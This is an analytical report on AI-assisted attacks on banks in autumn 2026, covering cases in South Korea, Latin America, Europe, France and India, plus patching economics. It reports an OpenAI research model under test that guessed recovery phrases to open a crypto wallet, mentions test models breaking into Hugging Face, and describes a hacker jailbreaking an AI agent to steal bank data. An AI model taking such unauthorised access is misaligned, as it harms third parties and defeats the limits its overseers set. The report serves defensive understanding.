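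Korean investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed AI tool for penetration testing, which is evidence that AI was involved. In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. ARTEX automates part of that work by scanning for vulnerabilities and planning an attack that uses them, and criminals can use it to do the same without permission.

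The American security company CrowdStrike also investigated and published its findings on 7 October. It concluded that a hacker believed to speak Chinese carried out the breaches between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The hacker seems to have wanted money.

CrowdStrike said the attacker used ARTEX with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and with xAI's Grok 4.6, all in separate sessions of Claude Code (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Claude Code is Anthropic's program for running AI agents that write and execute code. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, described the attacker as using ARTEX and Claude. But people can connect Claude Code to other companies'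 models, so a Claude model may have done little or none of the hacking.

AI tools therefore likely helped to break into Korean banks. How much they did without a person is less certain. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks when he spoke on 6 October. As of 8 October the police didn't know whether they were looking for one person or a group.

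### CyberCartel in Latin America

CyberCartel is a criminal group whose members have attacked Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. On 21 October the security company Straiker published an investigation of CARLIY0S, a system the group had built to coordinate attacks using commercial AI models. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, which relies on Straiker's work, reported more than 400 financial targets.

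According to Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, the group operated behind a front company called Hexagon Security Labs Mexico. The group built the system on PentAGI, a framework for running hacking agents, and gave different jobs to Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It set up four roles using Claude to weigh attack methods and debate targets, with one of the four acting as an arbiter that made the final decision.

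On 24 September, Straiker got access to a copy of the group's database of stolen credentials. It held 4,493 records collected by five "Grok miners". The contents included 2,911 email addresses, 903 account numbers, passwords, API keys and previously unknown exploits. Straiker also found more than 270 reports on weaknesses in victims' systems, covering May to September.

This evidence is unusual because it comes from the attackers' own files, including scripts and model settings. In most investigations, a security company has to infer the intruder's tools from the damage. If Straiker's dates are right, some of this activity happened before the Korean attacks, which would make Smalley's "first known" label out of date.

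However, Straiker has a commercial interest in its findings because it sells protection against AI attacks, and the news coverage doesn't include a second investigation. Some of the 400 targets may not have been breached. The 4,493 records average about 11 per target, and most seem to be email addresses. The theft is serious if the passwords and API keys work, but it's much smaller than the Korean one.

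"Fully automate" in The Information's headline also goes further than the evidence about decision-making. A settings file can show that the group intended Claude to choose the targets, but not how often a person overruled its choices.

### A hacker in Europe with an agent

On 20 November the security company SOCRadar published a reconstruction of another attacker's campaign against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. The attacker had stored his instructions to an AI agent and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on a server that anyone could open. Faisal summarized the findings in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*.

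The man wrote in misspelled French and had little technical skill. He had jailbroken his agent, meaning he had got round the safeguards that should have made its model refuse. Over nine days he typed 1,801 instructions, and the agent wrote the programs that scanned for weaknesses, exploited them and copied out the data. In one instruction, he asked for 13 files of 1,000 full records each, including international bank account numbers.

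The agent did the skilled work, but the man kept telling it what to do next, so it seems to have worked less independently than Faisal's headline suggests. He gave it about 200 orders a day, an average of one every seven minutes around the clock. Over the whole period, the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model, only about three for each order.

There is solid evidence that this campaign used AI, but it has little bearing on what Malhotra knew, because SOCRadar published its findings after he had spoken.

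### BRED

The attack on the French bank BRED Banque Populaire is a reason not to assume that every bank theft that autumn involved AI. BRED's notice to customers, *INFORMATION* (2026), confirmed that a cyberattack on 1 December had caused a data leak. *Cyberattack on French bank BRED exposes customer data, disrupts transactions* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the attacker obtained identity details and account numbers belonging to fewer than 3% of BRED's 1.7 million customers, or at most about 51,000 people.

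BRED temporarily shut down its website and app and delayed some transfers, while card payments continued normally. It found no fraudulent payments. The bank has not disclosed how the attacker got in or who the attacker might be, and nothing published so far suggests that an AI agent was involved.

BRED was the third French lender hit in about a month, according to ThreatRoundup's *BRED Bank Hack Exposes Customer IBANs, Freezes Online Banking* (2026). Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, another of the three, lost about €118 million in fraudulent transfers. That is far more than anyone has reported losing in the AI cases above, and there is no public evidence of AI in the Arkéa case either.

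AI might still have played a part in the BRED hack in France, since a bank may not be able to see which tools an intruder used. CyberCartel and the French-speaking hacker became known as AI users because outsiders got into their files. Until similar evidence emerges about BRED, the case should be classed as ordinary hacking.

### Does any case fit "test mode"?

The closest case to a theft of money by a model under test involved cryptocurrency. In June an internal OpenAI research model couldn't find the test tokens it needed to finish an assignment. It tried common recovery phrases, the strings of words that restore access to a cryptocurrency wallet, until one opened a wallet. Schenck (2026) wrote in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* that the model weighed the ethics of this before going ahead.

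Schenck called it minor theft, but the tokens may have had little or no market value. OpenAI's report refers to a "funded test cryptocurrency wallet", which could mean that the tokens were made for testing. No bank was involved, and the model wasn't trying to get customers' data.

Malhotra's description requires an agent that was under test and that took data from a bank. Here is how the cases compare.

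| Case | Public since (2026) | Was the agent under test? | Did it take bank data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test incidents | July to September | Yes | No known case |
| OpenAI model and crypto wallet | By 16 October | Yes | No |
| South Korean banks | 30 September | No | Yes |
| CyberCartel | 21 October | No | Apparently, according to Straiker |
| Customers' agents in US accounts | 22 October | No | None reported |
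| French-speaking hacker | 20 November | No | Probably |
| BRED | 2 December | No sign of AI | Yes |

No case has a yes in both columns, so the published reports don't support the description of "test mode" attacks on banks. Such attacks may still have happened, since most of the developers' victims remain unnamed.

He may have combined two stories, though this is an inference because he hasn't named his sources. The events in South Korea match almost everything in the description, including the AI agents, the banks abroad and the stolen data. The remaining detail, a model that attacked someone while it was being tested, matches the developers' incidents. The stories would have been easy to confuse because the trade press had presented the developers' incidents as news for bankers from the start. In *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, Crosman (2026) acknowledged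 that the intrusion hadn't affected the financial industry directly. The next month she covered Anthropic's incidents in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

Commentators combined the stories too. On 22 October, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, discussed the Axios story, CyberCartel and the attack on Hugging Face in a single post, *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026). He kept the cases apart in the text, but someone who read only the headline, about US banks "taking hits from AI agents", could easily think that rogue agents had robbed American banks.

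Alternatively, the phrase may come from South Korea alone. News reports repeatedly called ARTEX an autonomous penetration-testing tool, and someone summarizing them in a hurry could turn "an AI testing tool attacked banks" into "AI agents in test mode attacked banks". This explanation requires only one story and one mistake, which could have been a journalist's rather than the governor's. But "running in test mode" describes a model in a laboratory more naturally than a hacking tool, so a mixture with the developers' incidents seems somewhat more likely.

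On either explanation, the core of the remark came from South Korea, where the attacker was a criminal and "malicious" would be the right word. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) described the break-ins as AI-powered on 5 October, and the president and CrowdStrike did the same over the next two days. Malhotra is therefore slightly more likely to have made the remark at the RBI's press conference on 7 October than in the conclave speech on 3 October, though any later day in the month would fit as well.

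## How does AI change an attack on a bank?

AI helps an attacker most at the start, with finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it. It helps less if the attacker already has a stolen password, and least with getting money out of the bank and keeping it. Banks often need weeks to install a patch, so the main practical effect is that they have less time to fix a flaw before someone can exploit it.

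The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on computer security, judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient, and to let them work on a larger scale. It thought AI was unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

### From a flaw to stolen money

An intruder has to find a weakness, work out how to exploit it, get in, move from the first computer to the ones that matter, and then take something. An attack usually fails if it stalls at any stage, so making one stage ten times faster doesn't make the whole attack ten times faster.

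Finding a serious flaw used to take a specialist days or weeks of reading code. An AI model can work through the same code much faster, and an attacker can run many copies at once. Most of the evidence comes from software makers, who use these tools on their own products. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said major suppliers were now fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The project behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

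The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, reached a similar view in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It concluded that the most capable models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, many of them serious, though it had limited data on how people use the models in practice.

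Banks depend on long chains of commercial software, open-source software and outside suppliers, according to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), so these tools have a lot to search. Anyone can download open-source code and have a model examine it. A bank's own programs are harder to study because an outsider sees only how they respond. So AI probably helps attackers more with shared components than with software a bank wrote itself, and a flaw in a shared component affects many banks at once.

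Most flaws are not immediately useful to a thief. Many only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the computer used to be a rare skill. In ExploitGym, the test of this skill that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models had solved 78% of the tasks at least once. They may have failed many other attempts at those tasks, and an exploit that works on a test machine can still fail on a bank's server with different settings. But in an earlier forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected AI's help in finding flaws and writing exploits to be the most significant development, and so far that seems right.

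Many intruders skip all of this and log in. In July, Sophos (2026) reported that stolen or misused logins had become the main way in for ransomware gangs for the first time in more than three years. Intruders can also get in through an API, as they did in that autumn's thefts from Indian lenders. AI helps thieves collect passwords by making scams cheaper and more convincing across languages. Clumsy writing in Tamil or Marathi, two of India's 22 officially recognized languages, used to be a useful warning sign.

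A bank can resist this with fairly old-fashioned defences. If staff need a physical security key as well as a password, a thief with only the password can't log in, however well the scam email was written. A bank can also keep its most important systems off the internet, so that nobody outside can try to log in to them.

An intruder usually has to move from the first computer they reach, which may just run the public website, to the one that holds the accounts. That means learning how the network fits together and collecting more credentials, which used to take a skilled person days. Agents can do much of this work. For example, OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's systems.

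The UK's AI Security Institute measures this ability with "ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into and cross. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have now solved the hardest range the institute has built. The testers had not planted a flaw in it, so the models had to find their own way through.

A real bank can make an attack harder by separating its systems, so that someone who controls the website still can't send instructions to the payment system. It also has staff and software watching for intruders, and an agent that tries thousands of things in a few hours produces a lot of activity for them to detect. Hugging Face caught its intruder this way, but two of the victims in Anthropic's July cases noticed nothing.

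The ESRB thinks attackers can build AI agents into a pipeline that carries out an attack without human intervention, but cautions that this doesn't make every part of the attack autonomous. The French-speaking hacker who attacked European banks still typed about 200 instructions a day.

The last stage of an attack depends heavily on whether the thief wants data or money. A thief can copy data without an accomplice, and AI speeds up the tedious work of finding which stolen files are valuable.

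Stealing money is harder because thieves need people or accounts to receive it. In August 2018, thieves who had hacked Cosmos Bank in Pune used cloned cards to withdraw cash from ATMs in 28 countries within hours. Two days later they sent more money to an account in Hong Kong. They took about 940 million rupees in all, but they needed many people to withdraw the cash, and AI can't supply those people. Instant payments help a thief pass money through several accounts before anyone notices, but somebody still has to open or buy the accounts. In the AI cases of autumn 2026, the known losses were mostly data.

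### The race between exploit and patch

When a supplier publishes a patch, it protects the customers who install it but puts the others in more danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was. This used to be slow work that required skill, and banks had come to rely on that.

In a hypothetical example, a supplier publishes a patch and a bank takes 30 days to install it. If attackers need 20 days to produce a working exploit, the bank is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the bank is exposed for 29 days, nearly three times as long, even though it installs the patch as quickly as before.

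| Days for the bank to patch | Days for attackers to get a working exploit | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 29 |
| 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two rows for a 15-day patch may be the most important for a bank's board. A bank that halved its patching time to 15 days would have no exposure to slow attackers, because it would finish before the exploit existed, but it would still be exposed to fast attackers for two weeks. To cut that exposure to one day, it would have to patch in two days.

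Exposures also add up. If one flaw like this appears every month and each leaves the bank exposed for 10 days, the bank is exposed for 120 days a year, about a third of the time. At 29 days each, the total is 348 days, so the bank almost always has a known flaw that attackers can use to get in.

The example is simplified. A bank can be exposed for a month without a break-in, because attackers may be busy elsewhere or another defence may stop them. But the example also understates the risk by assuming that attackers start only when the patch comes out. If they find the flaw first, the bank is exposed even if it installs the patch within an hour of its release.

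### Why banks patch slowly

Thirty days sounds negligent when the patch itself may be a few lines of code, but banks have reasons for it.

Many banks keep their accounts on a core system that is decades old. They have since attached the mobile app, the card system, the UPI connection and the fraud checks to it, and most of the people who wrote the original code have retired. Nobody can be quite sure what a change will break, so staff test it on a copy of the system first. Staff learn little from the test if the copy doesn't closely match the real system.

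The fear of breaking something is reasonable. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, grounding flights and closing shops. The RBI found minor disruptions at ten Indian banks and non-bank lenders. No attacker was involved, and the affected companies had accepted the update promptly, as security experts usually recommend.

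Downtime also limits how quickly banks can patch. People make UPI payments at all hours, so a large bank that takes its systems down at three in the morning will still turn away some customers. Banks therefore save patches for planned maintenance and are reluctant to change their systems around salary days or festivals.

A bank may not know that software it buys contains a vulnerable component, because the supplier put it there. A small cooperative bank may depend on one company for nearly all of its technology, in which case it can patch only as fast as that company does.

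Some of the delay comes from spending too little on technology. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed several financial firms and warned that the most advanced models may expose weaknesses in the firms' existing arrangements, according to the law firm Linklaters.

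Simply telling banks to patch faster could make things worse. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised this risk as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reported his warning of new "operational and resilience challenges" if firms can't change, test and restore their systems fast enough to keep up with the patching.

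A bank that can't patch in time can instead switch off whatever is vulnerable, as most of Japan's regional banks did in October.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. For more than a decade, it contained two flaws, now known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a website's server and steal customers' data.

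*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. Many reports said that AI had helped to find the bugs, but if Whittaker is right, it mattered most in making old bugs exploitable. Banks and their suppliers presumably have long lists of bugs once marked harmless, and those lists may deserve another look.

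PHP's developers announced patches on 21 October and released them later that day. Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies advised organizations to install them at once or take their systems offline. But website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

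InfoQ also reported that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. Several security companies saw other attempts, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day.

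Those figures come from *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that a team at the security startup Tolmo built a working exploit in less than a day, about as fast as the attackers in the illustrative example. But this is one team's result on one pair of flaws, and the team was not trying to steal anything.

Japan reacted more visibly than most countries. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked people on social media to install the patches that same night. Takaoka's *【PHP騒動】地銀95行中85行が｢一部サービス停止｣* (髙岡, 2026) reported that 85 of the country's 95 regional banks suspended some services. MUFG Bank, the largest in Japan, stopped letting customers open investment trust accounts or upload identity documents. Mizuho Bank and Daiwa Securities carried out emergency maintenance, according to Xinhua's *No damage from PHP vulnerabilities reported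 in Japan* (2026).

The October disruption did not affect settlement between banks, according to the Japanese Bankers Association, as Qian (钱, 2026) reported in *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务*. This is probably because banks use PHP for web pages rather than for the systems that move money. A flaw in those systems would have left banks with a much worse choice. The disruption was a mild version of what the chair of Japan's banking lobby had warned of in June, that lenders might have to suspend ATMs and online banking if AI models became a serious threat, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026).

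On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had seen no successful break-ins, despite fears of a wave of them. Thomas Caspers of the German cyber agency, the BSI, told Politico that the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit".

By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers set up by a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful attacks, all on a configuration the researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. There was still no public report of a break-in at a real organization. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim when it couldn't confirm it.

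On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. In November, PHP's developers had to patch seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete October fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Even banks that had worked through the night on 21 October therefore had more work to do a month later.

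*PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the whole of what some people were calling "Black October" was an overreaction. There is some support for that view, because the exploits turned out to be unreliable outside favourable conditions, and would have been even if nobody had closed any web pages. But the security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard set-ups, and kept it private. If a criminal had built one on the first night, the Japanese banks would look prudent. Going a few days without opening investment accounts seems a reasonable way to avoid that risk, though banks can't do it every month.

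### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The PHP case also shows AI helping defenders, since Calif's researchers reported their discovery to the people who could fix it. Most of the thousand Linux patches are examples of this too. Thieves and software owners can use the same model to find a flaw, but owners have some advantages. A bank can let the model read its private code, have it attack a copy of the system, and use it to check software before it goes into service. A software maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Defenders can also use AI to watch for intruders, as Hugging Face did.

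But David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon began with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. A better model solves technical problems, but defenders still have to persuade a bank's payments department to accept two hours of downtime.

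Mistakes also do more harm to a bank than to a criminal. If a criminal's agent crashes a server or spends a night on an attack that fails, the criminal tries again. If a bank lets an agent shut down suspicious systems on its own, the agent may shut down the bank's payments in the middle of a business day. So the bank keeps a person in charge of such decisions, which slows its response. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), the IMF warned that attack and defence at machine speed can outpace human response.

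Whether AI's discovery of software flaws helps or harms a bank depends mostly on how quickly fixes get from the software maker to the bank's own servers. AI has sped up finding flaws and writing patches far more than it has sped up the bank's testing, approvals and maintenance schedule. A bank that installs patches within a day or two benefits, because flaws that have been there for years are disappearing. But if a bank takes a month, attackers can use each patch as a hint about how to get in, and there are now many more patches. That bank could be worse off for a while, even if every researcher involved means well.

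In the longer run, the number of old flaws should fall, which would favour defenders. Nobody knows how long that will take, because programmers and the AI models that now write much of their code keep adding new ones.

### Is any of this new?

Thieves have always looked for flaws, stolen passwords and raced against patches, and AI may only make them quicker. The NCSC partly agrees. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The tool the NCSC was hearing most about was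 ARTEX, the one investigators found traces of in South Korea.

A bank that uses strong logins, separates its systems and patches promptly is protected against most of what attackers' agents do, so banks have good reason not to panic or buy expensive products marketed as stopping "AI attacks".

It is a weaker argument for carrying on as before, because "promptly" now means sooner than it did. In the illustrative example, taking 30 days to patch was tolerable when attackers needed 20 days but bad when they needed only one, even though they used no new technique. The IMF likewise argues that the main danger to financial stability comes more from how far and how fast AI lets familiar attacks spread than from new types of attack.

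The NCSC sounded more alarmed a week later. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December after the two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest range, called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. The two statements are compatible, because the November one described what criminals were doing with cheap tools and the December one described what the best models can do in a test. But cheap models have tended to catch up with the best ones, and if they do so again, the reassuring part of the November assessment may soon be out of date.

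The number of successful attacks also appears to have jumped. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. The PHP flaws can't explain the rise, since the earliest known attempt to use them came on 17 October.

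Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all kinds of organizations and doesn't separate AI attacks from others. Some of the increase could come from one supplier's breach leading many of its customers to file reports, though such reports probably don't explain all of an eightfold rise. The rise is also hard to reconcile with statements from British officials, who were still saying on 3 November that they had seen a surge in patches but no matching rise in exploitation. They may have been looking at attacks on software flaws while many intruders were using passwords, or their figures may have been a few weeks behind.

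On 5 December the FBI also warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the warning covers banks, though a bank that is targeted is not necessarily breached. A month earlier, the NCSC had said that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years, a timeline that now looks somewhat too long.

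## What happened at Indian lenders in autumn 2026?

On 8 and 9 October, thieves took about $2 million from two Mumbai non-bank lenders by sending false payment instructions to the lenders' bank, ICICI. Similar thefts hit other Indian lenders and payment firms that autumn. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, concluded that criminals had used AI tools in a campaign against Indian firms, but nobody has published evidence that AI helped in the Mumbai theft.

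### The theft of 8–9 October

Most of what is known comes from a police complaint that Reuters reviewed. According to the Reuters story in VCCircle, more than 700 unauthorized instant transfers left accounts that the two lenders held with ICICI Bank, and hackers had compromised the API link that carried loan disbursal instructions to the bank. ICICI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The complaint is an allegation rather than the result of an investigation, and "compromised the link" could mean a failure at the lender, the bank, or a supplier in between.

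ICICI's link may differ in detail, but disbursal links generally work like this. Suppose a lender approves a loan of 200,000 rupees to a shopkeeper:

1. The lender's software looks up the shopkeeper's account number and bank branch code.
2. It writes a short message containing those details, the amount, the lender's own account to debit, and a reference number it has never used before.
3. It adds the lender's credentials, usually a secret key and often a digital signature made with a second key, and sends the message to the bank's server.
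4. The server checks the credentials, and often whether the message came from an internet address that the lender registered. It also checks that the reference number is new, that the amount is within the limit, and that the account holds enough money.
5. The bank debits the lender and sends the money through an instant payment system such as the Immediate Payment Service (IMPS). The shopkeeper's bank credits it within seconds.

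Normally no employee at the bank looks at any of this, because lenders compete on how fast they pay out, and having a clerk approve each payment would defeat the purpose of the link.

The bank's checks in step 4 cover only the sender. The bank doesn't have the shopkeeper's application, so it can't tell whether the shopkeeper exists. It checks that the sender knows the lender's secrets, but a thief who has stolen them would pass. The internet address check is somewhat harder to get past, but a thief who has taken over the lender's server is already sending from the right address.

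Instead of stealing credentials, a thief can change the lender's records. An entry in CERT-In's *Advisories* dated 20 November described thefts outside the financial sector in which attackers altered the business records or approvals that determine payments, then let the normal process pay out. At a lender, this might mean changing the account number on 50 approved loans. The lender's own software would then send 50 correctly signed instructions, and replacing the keys afterwards would not help.

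A stolen API key seems the most likely explanation for the October theft, though this is a guess. On 9 October, the second day of the theft, CERT-In warned that hackers were stealing API credentials to move money out of lenders' own systems. The agency had presumably been working on earlier cases, since it is unlikely to have investigated a theft and written a national warning within a day.

### Would a limit on each transfer have helped?

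More than 700 transfers totalled $2 million, so the average was a little under $2,857, or roughly 250,000 rupees. A transfer of that size probably didn't stand out much, because it is an ordinary amount for a personal loan and about half the 500,000 rupees that IMPS allows in one transfer.

Judging from that average, a typical transfer probably looked like a typical loan, but the individual amounts are not public. Some of the 700 may have been tiny and others well above $2,857, since CERT-In has seen attackers in other cases send small sums first to test whether a system would pay.

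To hold the loss from 700 transfers to $100,000, the bank would have had to cap each transfer at about $143, which would also have blocked nearly every genuine loan. Even then, the thieves could have sent more transfers. A cap on the daily total works better. If each lender had been limited to $100,000 a day, the two together could have lost at most $400,000 over the two days, a fifth of their actual loss. The daily cap would have delayed some loans on busy days.

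Banks often delay a customer's first payment to a new payee, but this usual defence against fraud also works badly for lenders, because almost everyone they pay is a new payee. The bank would do better to check each of the lender's payment instructions against a list of approved loans sent by a separate route, provided the thief hasn't also gained access to the list.

### The other thefts

Before the ICICI case, VK Venture, a payments firm in Navi Mumbai, lost 19.8 million rupees in 57 transfers within 94 minutes, according to *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud* (Assainar, 2026). The firm discovered the theft on 2 October, a national holiday, after its payments to retailers stopped going through. CERT-In later warned that attackers were choosing holidays and weekends, but the ICICI-linked theft took place on a Thursday and Friday.

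A week after the ICICI theft, money left the account that Central Bank of India holds at the RBI to settle payments with other banks. Despite its name, the bank is a commercial lender owned mostly by the government. *Central Bank Of India Reports ₹13.96 Crore Fraud Involving RBI Settlement Account* (Apraj, 2026) reports 187 unauthorized transfers to accounts at 36 banks between 15 and 17 October. The case matters for the governor's claim about banks closing weaknesses because the money came from a bank's own account.

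Niyogin Fintech lost 52.3 million rupees through its portal at AU Small Finance Bank and found out only when it compared its records with the bank's (Apraj, *Cyber Fraudsters Hack Fintech Firm’s Network*, 2026). Spandana Sphoorty, which makes small loans to poorer borrowers, told the stock exchange on 2 November that it had lost 78 million rupees to 82 accounts (IANS, *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud*, 2026). The loss equalled more than 40% of the group's profit for the previous quarter.

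| Victim | When (2026) | Loss | Transfers | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VK Venture | Found 2 October | 19.8 million rupees | 57 | 347,000 rupees |
| Two lenders banking with ICICI | 8–9 October | About $2 million | More than 700 | Under $2,900 |
| Central Bank of India | 15–17 October | 139.6 million rupees | 187 | 747,000 rupees |
| Spandana Sphoorty | Reported 2 November | 78 million rupees | Not given (82 accounts) | Unknown |
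| Niyogin Fintech | Date unclear | 52.3 million rupees | 21 | 2.5 million rupees |

The averages differ by a factor of about ten. Niyogin's average is five times the IMPS limit, so at least some of that money must have moved through another system. If one group carried out all five thefts, it adapted to what each victim's set-up allowed, but several groups could just as easily have been responsible.

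The total losses are much less certain. On 29 October, the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) put losses at small non-bank lenders above 3 billion rupees (over $30 million) and blamed Chinese hackers. More than two weeks later, Madhyamam (2026), another Malayalam newspaper, gave the same figure for losses over three months. The two papers may well be repeating one estimate. In Hindi, Jagran's *साइबर ठगों के निशाने पर फाइनेंस कंपनियां* (2026) reported that 12 firms around Delhi had lost more than 650 million rupees in three months.

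The losses in the table, excluding Central Bank of India, come to about a ninth of 3 billion rupees. Adding the Delhi cases brings the share to about a third. The rest would have to be thefts that the victims haven't disclosed, which is plausible because an unlisted lender has little reason to publicize a theft.

There is less evidence for the claim about Chinese hackers. Attackers in India have used ARTEX, the Chinese-developed tool used in the South Korean bank break-ins, and CrowdStrike believed the hacker in the South Korean case spoke Chinese. But anyone can use ARTEX, and the Indian agencies don't appear to have blamed any country.

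### Arrests and recoveries

Police have arrested a 49-year-old Mumbai man in the Central Bank of India case. They allege that 21 million rupees, about 15% of the stolen money, reached his account and was then transferred onward, withdrawn, or converted into USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar (Apraj, 2026, *Maharashtra Cyber Arrests 49-Year-Old Mumbai Man In ₹13.96 Crore RTGS Fraud*). The allegation, if true, would mean that he handled stolen money, but not necessarily that he hacked the bank. Investigators were still examining whether someone had compromised the payment processing system.

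No arrest or recovery in the ICICI-linked theft seems to have been made public. Spandana asked its bank to reverse the transfers and freeze the receiving accounts, and said it was claiming on its cyber fraud insurance. The chance of recovering money falls quickly once it leaves the first account, and cash and cryptocurrency are hard to freeze.

### The State Bank of India leak

State Bank of India (SBI), the country's largest lender, lost customers' data rather than money. By 21 October, the Singaporean Tamil-language newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026) had reported that a hack had exposed the personal information of 3,897 customers. "Personal information" could mean anything from a phone number to an identity number, and the harm depends a good deal on which. Aiyar writes that the records were on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to reach and where criminals often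 sell stolen data.

SBI disclosed the exposure itself, according to Business Standard's *From SBI to ICICI* (2026), which placed it in a long series of incidents at Indian banks. By 30 October, SBI knew whose records had been exposed, but Reuters reported that day that the bank was still investigating and had not yet identified the vulnerability the intruder had used.

SBI has more than 500 million customers, so the leak affected fewer than one in 100,000. The intruder may have taken only this data, for example from one supplier's file. But thieves also publish small samples to prove to buyers that they have more, and a larger theft is hard to rule out until the bank knows how the data leaked.

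In December, Aiyar attributed both this leak and the Mumbai theft to banks' connections to fintechs and vendors. That explanation fits the Mumbai theft, but he offers no evidence for it in SBI's case, and the bank hadn't reached that conclusion when Reuters reported on the leak. Without knowing which flaw the intruder used, SBI also couldn't say whether AI had helped find it.

### CERT-In and "Crafty Falcon"

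CERT-In's warnings became steadily more definite about AI. Its advisory of 9 October was titled "Threat Actors Exploiting Payment and Disbursement APIs for Unauthorised Fund Transfers in BFSI Entities" (BFSI means banking, financial services and insurance). According to Reuters's summary, CERT-In said the hackers were "possibly" using AI-assisted tools, though "possibly" may be Reuters's word.

CERT-In removed that doubt six days later. Its advisory of 15 October described a financially motivated campaign against Indian organizations in which attackers used publicly available AI hacking tools. The tools cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from days to a few hours. Victims that fixed only part of the problem were attacked again within days, on a larger scale.

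On 4 November, CERT-In named the campaign Crafty Falcon. Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud* (2026) lists the tools CERT-In had identified: ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. CyberCartel also built its system in Latin America on PentAGI, but sharing a tool doesn't mean the attackers are the same people.

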